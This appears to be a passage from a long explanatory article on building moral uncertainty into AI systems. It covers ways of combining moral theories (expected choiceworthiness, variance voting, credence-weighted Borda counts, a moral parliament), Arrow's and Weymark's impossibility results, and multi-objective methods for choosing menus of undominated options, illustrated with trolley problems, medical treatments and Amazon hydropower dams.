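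Davis-Stober and colleagues describe a further possibility, from mathematical psychology, in which a single person may be unsure of their preferences and answer according to whichever ranking they have in mind at that moment. The probabilities are then frequencies in one person's answers over repeated interviews. A learner that receives only anonymous comparisons cannot distinguish people with firm but conflicting rankings from people who waver between rankings. Asking the same people again would help, since only those with firm rankings would repeat their answers. Asking them how confident they are would help to separate doubt from both disagreement and wavering.

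The mathematics applies to all of these cases, but its meaning changes. For credences, the $1/n$ limit implies that anyone who faces the four-condition circle must have at least 25% doubt about one of the conditions. For shares, it implies that if everyone has a complete and transitive ranking, at least a quarter of them reject the same condition. A circle above a threshold is a sign of credences spread over conflicting theories. With shares, it is the voting paradox in which two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A.

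The right response may differ too. If everyone is 75% confident that soldiers should come first, acting on that view overrules nobody, and further argument might change everyone's mind. If three-quarters of people are certain of this and the rest are certain that civilians should come first, acting on the majority's view overrules a quarter of the population, however carefully the designer thinks. Halpern and colleagues warn against simply mirroring the population on highly contested questions, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. A system that has to handle both doubt and disagreement could store an uncertain ordering for each group alongside the group's share of the population, instead of multiplying them into a single figure.

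## Combining moral theories into one ranking instead

A designer who holds credences in several moral theories can average the theories' scores for each option, weighting each theory by its credence. This gives every option one score and so produces a total order. The method is the main rival to Eckersley's proposal, and it yields a single recommendation without requiring anyone to know which theory is right.

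The standard version is maximising expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons in favour of an option. If $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$ and $W_i(a)$ is the choiceworthiness of option $a$ under that theory, the rule is to pick the option with the highest

$$EC(a) = \sum_i C_i \, W_i(a).$$

Their main argument is that moral uncertainty should work like any other kind. Suppose a bet pays one dollar if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The answer is a necessary truth, so no chance is involved, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay up to ten cents for the bet. They see no reason to treat uncertainty about necessary moral truths differently.

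The rule also allows hedging. In one of their cases, Susan has 50% credence that the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. Option A is permissible if it doesn't and extremely wrong if it does, option C is the reverse, and option B is slightly wrong either way. Expected choiceworthiness favours B, for the same reason that Jill should prescribe the drug that relieves her patient without curing him. A rule that follows the most probable theory would never choose B, because neither theory ranks it first.

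### Theories with different units

The sum is meaningful only if one unit of choiceworthiness counts for the same under every theory. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) uses a trolley problem to show what can go wrong. A runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while a simple deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes. For example, there might be five people on the main track and an agent with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology.

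| Theory | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Deontology, multiplied by 10 | −10 | 0 |

With the first version of deontology, diverting scores $0.6 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times (-1) = -1$ and doing nothing scores $0.6 \times (-5) = -3$, so the agent diverts the trolley. With the second version, diverting scores $-0.6 - 4 = -4.6$ and doing nothing still scores $-3$, so the agent does nothing. Yet the two versions are the same theory on different scales, just as a temperature is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained software agents on both versions, the change of scale strongly affected what the agents did.

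MacAskill and colleagues show that a judgement shared by two theories can fail to give them a common unit, even when the theories are closely related. Utilitarianism adds up welfare, and prioritarianism gives extra weight to people who have less of it. Both imply that saving two people in identical situations is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one person might serve as the unit. Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years, and prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the gain is 9 under utilitarianism and $\sqrt{25} - \sqrt{16} = 1$ under prioritarianism. For a 64-year-old, it is still 9 under utilitarianism but about 0.54 under prioritarianism. One prioritarian unit is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 16.5 in the second.

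### Giving each theory equal influence

If no common unit exists, a designer can choose one that gives equally credible theories the same influence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as equal under every theory. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that sort all options into two categories. Suppose someone has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If Lockhart's rule covers all possible options, lying is as bad under the first theory as those ten billion lives are under the second, so the person could not lie to a murderer to save their own family.

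MacAskill and colleagues instead equalise the variance, which measures how widely a theory's scores are spread around their average. This method, variance voting, replaces each score with

$$\frac{W_i(a) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the theory's average score and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. They justify it geometrically. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on the decision, so they measure a theory's influence by the distance of its scores from the nearest such set of equal scores. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation.

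In the trolley problem, both versions of deontology now score diverting −1 and doing nothing 1, while utilitarianism scores them 1 and −1. Neither the arbitrary factor of ten nor the number of people on the track affects these scores any longer. With only two options, every theory that distinguishes them scores one 1 and the other −1, so the theory with more credence wins whether five people or five million are in danger.

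The designer can account for the stakes by measuring the spread over many situations. MacAskill and colleagues consider measuring it over all possible options but tentatively prefer using only those available in the current decision, partly because nobody could survey every possible option.

Variance voting does answer one of Eckersley's complaints, that total welfare and average welfare will swamp each other under any fixed exchange rate. Its exchange rate isn't fixed, because it depends on the spread of the scores, which changes with the options. Here are the normalised scores for the four populations from the impossibility theorem: $A$ (10 billion people with excellent lives), $M$ (the same 10 billion with slightly better lives, plus 990 billion people with barely worthwhile lives), and $P_2$ and $P_3$ (a trillion people at welfare 2 and 3, respectively).

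| Population | Total welfare, normalised | Average welfare, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | −1.41 | 1.73 |
| $M$ | 0 | −0.59 |
| $P_2$ | 0 | −0.59 |
| $P_3$ | 1.41 | −0.56 |

With equal credence in the two views, $P_3$ ranks first, but $A$ takes first place once credence in average welfare exceeds about 55%. Both views affect the ranking, but the impossibility theorem still applies because the ranking is a total order. Equal credences put $P_3$ above $A$, which violates Quality, and $A$ above $M$, which violates Dominance Addition. At 60% credence in average welfare, the ranking satisfies Quality on these four populations but still violates Dominance Addition.

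### Counting ranks

Some moral theories may only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as an example, since it ranks murder below lying but gives no way to say how far below. For such theories, MacAskill proposed a Borda count weighted by credence. Under each theory, an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. Its final score is the sum of its points under each theory, multiplied by the credence in that theory.

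In their example, a judge is almost sure that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot and kill people if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 0.35 | convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 0.34 | retrial, acquit, convict |
| A deontological theory | 0.31 | acquit, retrial, convict |

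Following the most probable theory would mean convicting an innocent man, which the other two theories rank last. The Borda scores are 0.70 for convicting, 1.34 for a retrial and 0.96 for acquitting, so the judge orders a retrial. When there are no ties, the scores depend only on pairwise probabilities, so anyone with an uncertain ordering can apply the rule without further information.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Borda count to the rules that many voting theorists favour, which choose any option that beats each of the others head-to-head. Under those rules, evidence that raises credence in a theory can change the winner to an option that the theory ranks lower, which never happens under the Borda count. In a military example with five theories, a commander's credence in one theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, and under one such rule the winning plan changes to one that this theory ranks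 below the previous winner.

Borda scoring can also pick a different winner when a losing option is removed. Suppose a manager has credence 0.3 in a theory that ranks three job candidates A, B, C from best to worst, 0.3 in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 0.4 in one that ranks them C, A, B. Candidate C wins with a Borda score of 1.1, against 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B. If A then withdraws, B beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, although neither B nor C has changed. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, noting that the usual worry about such reversals is that voters will misreport their preferences for tactical reasons, which cannot happen with moral theories.

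Splitting an option in two can also change the result. In an example they credit to the philosopher Graham Oddie, the Borda count ranks flicking a switch to divert a trolley highest. But if the designer lists flicking the switch left and flicking it right as separate options, even though both have the same effect, doing nothing ranks highest. They propose giving every option a size, so that the two halves together count for as much as the original.

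The philosopher Christian Tarsney raised two objections in *Normative Uncertainty and Social Choice* (2019). First, the Borda count implicitly turns rankings into scores. It treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from second to third, but an ordinal theory provides no information about the size of those steps. Second, Tarsney doubts that there is any natural way to assign sizes to options that keeps irrelevant facts about the situation from affecting the verdict. For instance, a robot with two arms has more ways to flick a switch than a robot with one, and it is hard to say why that should matter or how to rule it out in general.

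Tarsney starts from the same voting analogy as MacAskill but proposes the uncovered set, which discards an option only if another option beats it head to head and does at least as well against all the others. This test can leave several options to choose from.

### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who was working on the problem with Toby Ord, suggested in 2009 that a morally uncertain person imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain, trading support on matters they care little about for support on matters they care a lot about, and then vote. The person does what the parliament decides.

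Under ordinary majority voting, the delegates of a theory with 51% credence would win every vote and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each question, with an option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. This pretence gives smaller delegations some bargaining power without the danger of a real lottery. Ecoffet and Lehman illustrate that danger with a theory that has 0.1% credence and recommends a disastrous action. If an agent drew a theory at random for each decision, over a thousand decisions it would have a 63% chance of carrying out the disaster at least once.

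The parliament is attractive because it does not need a common unit. The delegates only need to know how much their own theory gains from one concession compared with another. But the parliament gives no definite answer without a specific bargaining procedure, which a programmer would have to choose.

### Building the methods into machines

Kyle Bogosian argued for using such methods in AI in *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines* (2017). Earlier attempts to program ethics mostly began by picking a moral theory, which gives everyone who rejects that theory good reason to object to the machine. Bogosian argued that because philosophers persistently disagree, machines should be fundamentally uncertain about morality, and he outlined a framework for this based on MacAskill's work. Ecoffet and Lehman call the paper the first discussion of moral uncertainty in AI, but note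 that it contains no concrete algorithms or experiments. Eckersley starts from the same premise as Bogosian, but Bogosian's machine resolves the uncertainty itself.

In *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021), Andreia Martinho, Maarten Kroesen and Caspar Chorus estimate the credences for such a machine from people's choices. They use a latent class model, a statistical method that sorts people into a few groups with different priorities and estimates the size of each group. The group sizes serve as the machine's credences. They illustrate the method with an imagined society where AI systems choose public policies. In this example, a system that combines several sets of moral preferences sometimes chooses a different policy from a system that has only one.

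Suppose 70% of people belong to a group that gives a road scheme a score of 1, and 30% to a group that gives it −4. The weighted average is −0.5, so the system rejects a scheme that most people mildly support. That may be fair, but only if a point means the same for both groups. The method also treats shares of the population as if they were credences. The disagreement between the two systems does not show which of them chose better.

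Ecoffet and Lehman used reinforcement learning to train agents in gridworlds, simple environments where an agent moves between squares. They compared variance voting with a method they call Nash voting, which represents each theory as a simulated player with a fixed budget of votes. At every step, each player spends some of its votes for or against the available actions. The program weights the votes by credence and carries out the action with the highest total. The players learn by competing with each other. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

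One flaw of Nash voting appeared in the basic trolley problem, where the agent always followed the theory with more credence, no matter how many people were on the track. This happened because each player cast all its votes for its favourite action. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and did not know the stakes of the second, the players learned to save votes, and the number of people began to affect the agent's choice.

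The second flaw appeared when the agent had three options. With five people on the main track, it could push a large man into the trolley's path, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing.

| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is a close second under both theories. At equal credences it has the highest expected score, −1.5 compared with −2.5 for either alternative. Nash voting almost never chose it, because the player with more credence could impose its first choice and had no reason to compromise.

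Variance voting avoided both flaws. It responded to the number of people at risk because Ecoffet and Lehman averaged each theory's variance over all the situations the agent might meet, which had between one and ten people on the track. It also chose the compromise when credences were similar.

But variance voting had its own flaw, because adding an option that neither theory would ever recommend could change the agent's choice. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the basic trolley problem, with a score of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, and the agent became much more likely to do nothing. With five people on the track, and each theory's variance measured over the three options, the doomsday action raises utilitarianism's standard deviation to about 140, which shrinks the four-point advantage of diverting the trolley to 0.03. Deontology's standard deviation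 is only about 4.5, so its one-point preference for doing nothing becomes 0.22. Diverting then wins only if credence in utilitarianism is above about 89%, compared with 50% without the doomsday action.

Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once, in very simple environments, so the exact boundaries between choices mean little. But the flaw follows from the formula, so it does not depend on training. Removing dominated options before normalising would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend this to harder ones. Real agents always have terrible options that nobody is considering, and under variance voting the designer's choice of which ones to list can determine what the agent does.

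### When credences depend on the action

So far, each theory has had the same credence for every option. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should vary with the circumstances, and even with the action. For example, a small robot with little computing power might predict consequences badly, which could be a reason to give less weight to utilitarian evaluations that rely on those predictions.

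In one example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a store of insulin, which many patients may need because of a blockade, or one unconscious patient. The robot has 60% credence in act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, and 40% in a two-level theory, which uses rules where they exist and calculates consequences elsewhere. Saving the insulin ranks higher under both theories, scoring 1 against 0 under act utilitarianism and 4 against 3 under the two-level theory.

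Because its predictions are poor, the robot multiplies its credence in any evaluation that relies on them by 0.1, then rescales the credences so that they add up to 1. Both evaluations of the insulin rely on predictions, so the credences there stay at 0.6 and 0.4. But the two-level theory has a rule about saving people in danger and needs no prediction to evaluate saving the patient. For that action the credences become about 0.13 and 0.87. The expected scores are

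$$\text{insulin: } 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 4 = 2.2, \qquad \text{patient: } 0.13 \times 0 + 0.87 \times 3 \approx 2.61.$$

The robot saves the patient, although both theories favour the insulin. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one option above another whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen under a broad class of methods, including expected choiceworthiness, if circumstances can shift the credences for each action freely enough.

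They regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, not a defect. In the best-known case, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a larger share of men than of women overall, even though individual departments admitted women at higher rates. This happened because more women applied to the departments that were hardest to get into. The comparison is apt, but it seems to count against the robot's decision. At Berkeley the overall figures were misleading and the department figures were the ones to trust, so by analogy the verdict to trust would be the one both theories share.

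The method also requires more comparability than ordinary expected choiceworthiness. Adding 1 to both of act utilitarianism's scores does not change the theory, and with fixed credences it would not change the decision, since both options would gain equally. Under this method, it raises the insulin's score to 2.8 and the patient's to only about 2.74, so the robot saves the insulin instead. A designer could avoid both problems by treating a poor prediction as uncertainty about the facts. The robot would then adjust its estimate of how many people the insulin will save without changing its credence in utilitarianism.

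### One reward or several

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, question whether a single number can represent morality. "Metanormative theory" here means the study of concepts that all normative subjects share, such as reasons, goodness and obligation. They use it to assess three existing proposals for moral agents trained by reinforcement learning.

The first proposal gives the agent one "true ethical utility function". Knoks and Slavkovik find this clear, because it makes sense to call an action morally better when it scores higher. But under this proposal an action can be good or bad in only one respect, whereas people usually see several reasons for and against the same action.

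The second trains an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, by switching between a strategy that maximises points and one learnt from examples of good behaviour. The rewards behind the learnt strategy include a penalty for eating ghosts (about −0.97) but also a bonus for clearing the board (about 0.55). Knoks and Slavkovik object that this mixes moral and ordinary goals, so there is no separate standard for judging whether the agent's behaviour is moral.

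Knoks and Slavkovik prefer the third proposal, which uses a vector with one reward for each value, because different rewards can represent different reasons. Its weakness is that it ranks the values lexicographically, in the same order in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise might outweigh a concern for someone's welfare. A weighted sum could allow for that, since a large enough loss on one value can outweigh a small gain on another. The objection therefore applies to lexicographic rankings but not to expected choiceworthiness. Knoks and Slavkovik also make the more general point that a system should be able to explain its verdict by citing the reasons on each side, which is a reason to keep the separate scores even if the system later combines them.

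### Arrow's theorem

Every method so far has some awkward feature, and for methods that use only rankings there is a proof that this is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow published it in 1950. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, here moral theories, each with a complete and transitive ranking. A rule must turn any such set of rankings into a collective ranking that meets these conditions:

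- The collective ranking is complete and transitive.
- If every voter ranks $x$ above $y$, so does the collective ranking (the weak Pareto principle).
- The collective ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how each voter ranks $x$ and $y$ (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.

Arrow proved that no rule meets them all. Different methods give up different conditions.

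| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Follow the theory with the most credence | no dictator, as long as the credences stay fixed |
| Rank each pair by majority of credence | transitivity, since cycles can occur |
| Credence-weighted Borda count | independence |
| Rank a pair only if all theories agree | completeness |

The Borda count breaks independence. Suppose we have 60% credence in the ranking A, B, C and 40% in B, C, A. Option B wins by 1.4 to 1.2. If the second ranking changes to B, A, C, then option A wins by 1.6 to 1.4, even though both theories still rank A and B as they did before.

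Arrow's theorem concerns how a rule combines rankings, and it applies even if every voter is honest. Eckersley's paper wrongly suggests that the theorem rests on incentive compatibility, the requirement that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Misreporting is the subject of a separate theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. Moral theories cannot vote tactically, so combining them avoids the problem Gibbard and Satterthwaite identified, but Arrow's theorem still applies.

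Expected choiceworthiness avoids this impossibility because it uses the scores each theory gives the options, not only their rankings. It needs a scale that the theories share. With one, the comparison between two options depends only on the scores of those two, no single theory has to dictate the ranking, and the result is complete and transitive. Variance voting builds its scale from the available options, so the comparison between two options can again depend on which others are available, as it did with the doomsday action.

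### Allowing the collective ranking to be incomplete

Eckersley is willing to give up completeness, but in 1984 the economist John Weymark showed that this does little to escape Arrow's theorem. If the collective ranking must be transitive but may leave pairs unranked, and Arrow's other requirements on the rule stay in place, a group of voters, called an oligarchy, replaces the dictator. Whatever the other voters prefer, the oligarchy's unanimous strict preferences become the collective ones, and if two of its members strictly disagree about a pair of options, the collective ranking leaves that pair incomparable.

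A dictatorship is an oligarchy with only one member. At the other extreme, the oligarchy can include every theory, and the collective ranking then contains only the rankings that all the theories share. This is the unanimity rule that turns a set of utility functions, or an uncertain ordering, into a partial order.

Weymark's theorem implies that credences can have very little effect in such a system. They can determine which theories belong to the oligarchy, but a member with 1% credence can block a comparison just as effectively as one with 60%. A safe way to build a partial order from an uncertain ordering is to discard the least probable rankings and require unanimity among the rest, but this is an oligarchy of the same kind. A designer who wants credences to have a more gradual effect must give up transitivity or independence, or find a common scale.

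Weymark assumed that the voters' own rankings are complete. In *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, Maria Silvia Pini, Francesca Rossi, Kristen Brent Venable and Toby Walsh allowed voters' rankings to be partial too. They distinguish ordinary dictators from weak dictators. The collective ranking may leave a weak dictator's strict preferences undecided, but it never reverses them. If the voters can disagree, the unanimity rule has no ordinary dictator, but every voter is a weak dictator. They prove that a version of Arrow's impossibility holds even when all the rankings may be partial, under certain restrictions on the form of the collective ranking.

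### A single verdict or an undecided comparison

Combining theories always yields an action, or a tie that a coin toss can settle, which is an advantage when an agent has seconds to act and nobody to ask. It also picks out sensible hedges. In Susan's case, each theory ranks a different option first and both rank option B second, so requiring unanimity leaves all three options incomparable. A list of undominated options would include the cautious option B and two that risk doing something extremely wrong, without distinguishing between them.

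Combining theories into one ranking requires inputs that the designer may not have. Expected choiceworthiness needs a common scale. Variance voting and the Borda count do not, but they depend on how the designer lists the options. MacAskill and colleagues also set aside theories that leave some options incomparable, so someone with credence in Broome's range of critical levels could not use their methods without first forcing that theory into a total order. And someone who sees only the final recommendation can't tell how much it depends on these decisions. For example, with five people on the track and 60% credence in utilitarianism, whether the agent diverts the trolley or does nothing depends on the units used for deontology, or on whether the agent could also press a doomsday button.

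Partial orders avoid the common scale, but doing without it completely also has a drawback. The two theories disagree about diverting the trolley, so requiring unanimity leaves the choice undecided even if a million people are on the track.

A designer who can set rough limits on the scale between theories can take a middle course. Suppose one unit of deontology is worth $k$ units of utilitarianism, where $k$ is between 1 and 10. With 60% credence in utilitarianism and $X$ people on the track, diverting scores $-0.6 - 0.4k$ and doing nothing scores $-0.6X$. If five people are in danger, diverting is better only when $k$ is below 6, so the comparison is undecided. If ten are in danger, diverting is better for every $k$ in the range, so the agent can divert. Each value of $k$ gives an expected-choiceworthiness function, and the set of these functions defines a partial order. This order makes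 full use of the credences, unlike one that requires unanimity among the theories, and it leaves options unranked when the result depends on the exact value of $k$.

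## Working out which options belong on the menu

When a ranking doesn't decide between several options, the algorithm still has to choose which to show people. Eckersley gave MIT Technology Review the example of a system that helps with medical decisions, which could present three treatments instead of recommending one. One would maximise the patient's life span, one would minimise suffering and one would minimise cost.

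Suppose a patient has five possible treatments. The table gives invented scores, with suffering on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Treatment | Years of life | Suffering | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 10 | 8 | £60,000 |
| New drug | 8 | 4 | £40,000 |
| Older drug | 6 | 6 | £45,000 |
| Palliative care | 2 | 1 | £20,000 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 6 | £2,000 |

The new drug dominates the older drug because it gives more years of life with less suffering at a lower cost, so the older drug is left off the menu. The other four treatments stay on it because nothing dominates them. Surgery gives the longest life, palliative care involves the least suffering and monitoring costs the least, and nothing can dominate a treatment that is strictly best on one objective. The new drug isn't best on any objective, but surgery is the only other treatment that gives at least as many years, and it involves twice as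 much suffering.

Eckersley's three options would be surgery, palliative care and monitoring. That list omits the new drug, which many patients might choose because it causes half the suffering of surgery, though it gives two fewer years of life. Picking the best option on each objective can also produce a bad list when options tie. If another treatment had the same £2,000 cost and the same suffering as monitoring but gave only two years of life, a program that compared only costs might list it instead of monitoring, even though monitoring dominates it.

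### Undominated options and winning options

Decision theorists distinguish two rules for what to keep. Under maximality, an option stays unless a single alternative beats it under every ranking. Under E-admissibility, an option stays only if it comes first under at least one ranking. Suppose the designer thinks two rankings deserve consideration:

$$\text{surgery} \succ \text{new drug} \succ \text{palliative care}$$

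$$\text{palliative care} \succ \text{new drug} \succ \text{surgery}$$

Surgery beats the new drug only under the first ranking, and palliative care beats it only under the second, so maximality keeps the new drug. E-admissibility removes it because it comes second under both rankings. E-admissibility would also remove Susan's cautious option in the chimpanzee case for the same reason.

The two rules come from research on decisions where people know the probabilities only roughly. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares them using bets on a coin whose probability of landing heads, $p$, is somewhere between 28% and 70%. Four of these bets are enough to show how the rules differ.

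| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads bet | 4 | 0 | $4p$ |
| Tails bet | 0 | 4 | $4(1-p)$ |
| Mixed bet | 3 | 2 | $2+p$ |
| Safe bet | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

The safe bet never has the highest expected payoff, because the tails bet does better whenever $p$ is below about 41% and the mixed bet does better whenever $p$ is above 35%. E-admissibility therefore removes the safe bet, but maximality keeps it because no single alternative does better across the whole range.

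The argument for removing the safe bet is that some other bet has a higher expected payoff whatever $p$ is. But the person choosing doesn't know which bet that is, and a cautious person who wants the highest guaranteed expected payoff would choose the safe bet. Its expected payoff is always 2.35, while that of the mixed bet falls to 2.28 if $p$ is 28%, and the other two can do much worse. E-admissibility could also remove the cautious choice when $p$ is the credence in a moral theory, if the designer can only say that it lies between 28% and 70%.

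Both menus shrink as the range of probabilities narrows. If it narrows to a single probability, both rules maximise expected utility, as *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) points out. Another rule, interval dominance, removes an option only if its highest possible expected payoff is below the lowest possible expected payoff of some alternative. Troffaes shows that this leaves a longer menu than maximality, but it might serve as a quick first filter. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, tested this filter with three algorithms for finding the maximal options. It sped up only one, and their new algorithm was the fastest in every test without the filter.

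E-admissibility also depends on how the designer writes down the rankings. When a set of utility functions defines a partial order, adding weighted sums of those functions to the set leaves the order unchanged, so maximality still gives the same menu, but E-admissibility may give a different one. If the only two scores are years of life and freedom from suffering, the new drug scores highest on neither. If the designer adds a third score, years of life minus suffering, the new drug scores highest with 4, against 2 for surgery and 1 for palliative care.

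Maximality is usually the safer rule when people will choose from the menu. An option that nobody wants takes some of their attention, but they can't choose a good compromise that the algorithm has already removed.

### What weighted sums miss

A common way to build a menu is to combine the objectives into a weighted sum, find the best option, then change the weights and repeat. This misses any option in a dent in the Pareto front, such as rescue plan B, which saves four soldiers and four civilians. At every weight, B scores lower than at least one of plan A (ten soldiers) and plan C (ten civilians), so even a program that tried a thousand different weights would never find it.

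On a graph of soldiers and civilians saved, the straight line between A and C passes through $(5,5)$. B is at $(4,4)$, below the line. If B saved six people from each group, it would be above the line and would win for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

Such dents occur in real planning problems too. *Efficiently Approximating High-Dimensional Pareto Frontiers for Tree-Structured Networks Using Expansion and Compression* (Bai, Shi and colleagues, 2023) plots the exact trade-off between hydroelectric power and river connectivity in the basin of the Tapajós, a tributary of the Amazon. This Pareto front is not convex, so a planner who only changed the weights would miss some of its options.

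*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a smaller set, called a convex coverage set. For every choice of positive weights that add up to 1, it includes at least one option with the highest weighted sum. Plans A and C form such a set. A fourth plan that saved five people from each group would tie with both at equal weights, but it could be left out because A already has the highest sum at those weights.

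A convex coverage set is enough if people trade off the objectives at fixed rates, even if nobody knows the rates yet. Hayes and colleagues give the example of goods bought and sold on an open market, where the prices are the weights and may change from day to day.

The set is also enough if people accept random choices and care only about averages. A coin toss between A and C saves five soldiers and five civilians on average, more of each than B saves. In general, for any option on the Pareto front, some random mix of options from the set does at least as well on average. But a single toss saves ten people from one group and nobody from the other. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a system that picked their medicines at random.

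A program can find options in a dent by setting minimum scores instead of weights. If it looks for the plan that saves the most civilians while saving at least four soldiers, it finds B. With two objectives, repeating the search for every possible minimum finds every undominated pair of scores.

### A menu of dams for the Amazon

Comparing five treatments takes only ten pairwise checks, but some problems have too many options to list. MIT Technology Review's article on Eckersley also describes a project by Carla Gomes, a computer scientist at Cornell University, to evaluate new hydroelectric dams in the Amazon basin. The dams provide clean energy but alter rivers and disrupt wildlife. Gomes and her collaborators published the results in *Science* in 2022.

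In that study, Flecker, Shi and colleagues, in *Reducing adverse impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion*, counted 158 dams that were operating or under construction and another 351 proposals. Since a plan can include or leave out each dam, there are $2^{509}$ possible combinations, or about $10^{153}$. They scored the combinations on generating capacity and five environmental objectives:

- River connectivity: how much of the river network remains free of barriers to fish and boats.
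- Sediment transport: how much nutrient-rich sediment reaches the floodplains downstream.
- Flow regulation: how far reservoirs change the amount and timing of the river's flow.
- Fish diversity: how much the dams threaten places with many species, especially species found nowhere else.
- Greenhouse gases: how much the reservoirs emit.

They chose these five objectives because they could estimate each one at every site. About 30 million people in the basin depend on the natural processes that the objectives describe, for fishing, farming and transport.

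The objectives conflict because of geography. Cary Institute's *Reducing negative impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion on people and nature* (2022) explains that dams in steep Andean valleys have smaller reservoirs, so they flood less land and emit less methane. They also hinder long-distance fish migration less. But they trap mountain sediment that sustains the floodplains, and they tend to alter the river's flow more.

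### From the headwaters to the sea

The algorithm behind the study takes advantage of the way rivers branch. Wu, Gomes-Selman and colleagues, in *Efficiently Approximating the Pareto Frontier*, published the original version in 2018. It works as follows:

1. Convert the river network into a tree. Each part of the river without a dam site inside it becomes a node, and each dam site becomes a link between two nodes. The river mouth is the root.
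2. Start at the headwaters, where no dam site lies upstream.
3. Where two branches meet, combine every partial plan for one branch with every partial plan for the other. For each combination, try all four ways of building or not building the dams that separate the branches from the junction.
4. Discard every partial plan that another one dominates.
5. Move downstream and repeat. The plans that remain at the river mouth form the Pareto front.

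In the 2018 version, this converted more than four million river segments into 468 nodes joined by 467 dam sites.

A small example shows why the algorithm can discard plans so early. Suppose two tributaries flow into a 10 km stretch of river. The northern one is 50 km long and the southern one 30 km, and each has a dam site where it joins the main river. The northern dam would produce 5 units of energy and the southern dam 6. Connectivity is the length of river a fish can reach from downstream.

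| Dams built | Energy | Connected length |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 90 km |
| North only | 5 | 40 km |
| South only | 6 | 60 km |
| Both | 11 | 10 km |

Building only the southern dam dominates building only the northern one, so the algorithm discards the "north only" plan before evaluating anything downstream. If the rest of the basin has a million partial plans, discarding this one avoids evaluating a million combinations.

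It is safe to do this because of how the scores build up. For connectivity and sediment, the score at node $u$ is

$$z_u = r_u + \sum_v t_v z_v.$$

Here $r_u$ is what the node itself contributes, $z_v$ is the score of an upstream branch $v$, and $t_v$ is the share that gets past the dam site between them. For connectivity, $t_v$ is 0 if there is a dam and 1 if there isn't, while for sediment, a dam lets through some fraction. Since $t_v$ is never negative, a better result upstream cannot make the downstream total worse. Energy adds up. So in any complete plan that includes the northern dam but not the southern one, a planner could swap them and do at least as well on every objective.

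The order in which branches are combined also matters. In the full Amazon tree, 44 branches meet at the root, too many to combine at once, so Wu and colleagues added artificial junctions where only two branches meet at a time. The algorithm discards dominated plans after each step. In one test on the western Amazon, this reduced the number of partial plans from 3.9 billion to about 23,000 and the running time from nearly five hours to 0.04 seconds.

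### Rounding with a guarantee

Even after this pruning, the number of undominated plans can grow exponentially. Wu and colleagues therefore round each score down at every node. If two partial plans then have the same rounded scores on every objective, the algorithm keeps only one.

The size of the rounding step controls the error. For connectivity and sediment, each node's step is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of what that node contributes, so the total loss is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a plan's true score. (Energy needs a slightly different rounding scheme but has the same guarantee.)

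Let $z(\pi)$ be the true score of plan $\pi$ on some objective and $\hat z(\pi)$ its rounded score. For any plan $\pi$ on the exact Pareto front, the algorithm keeps some plan $\pi'$ whose rounded scores are at least as high on every objective. So

$$z(\pi') \ge \hat z(\pi') \ge \hat z(\pi) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,z(\pi).$$

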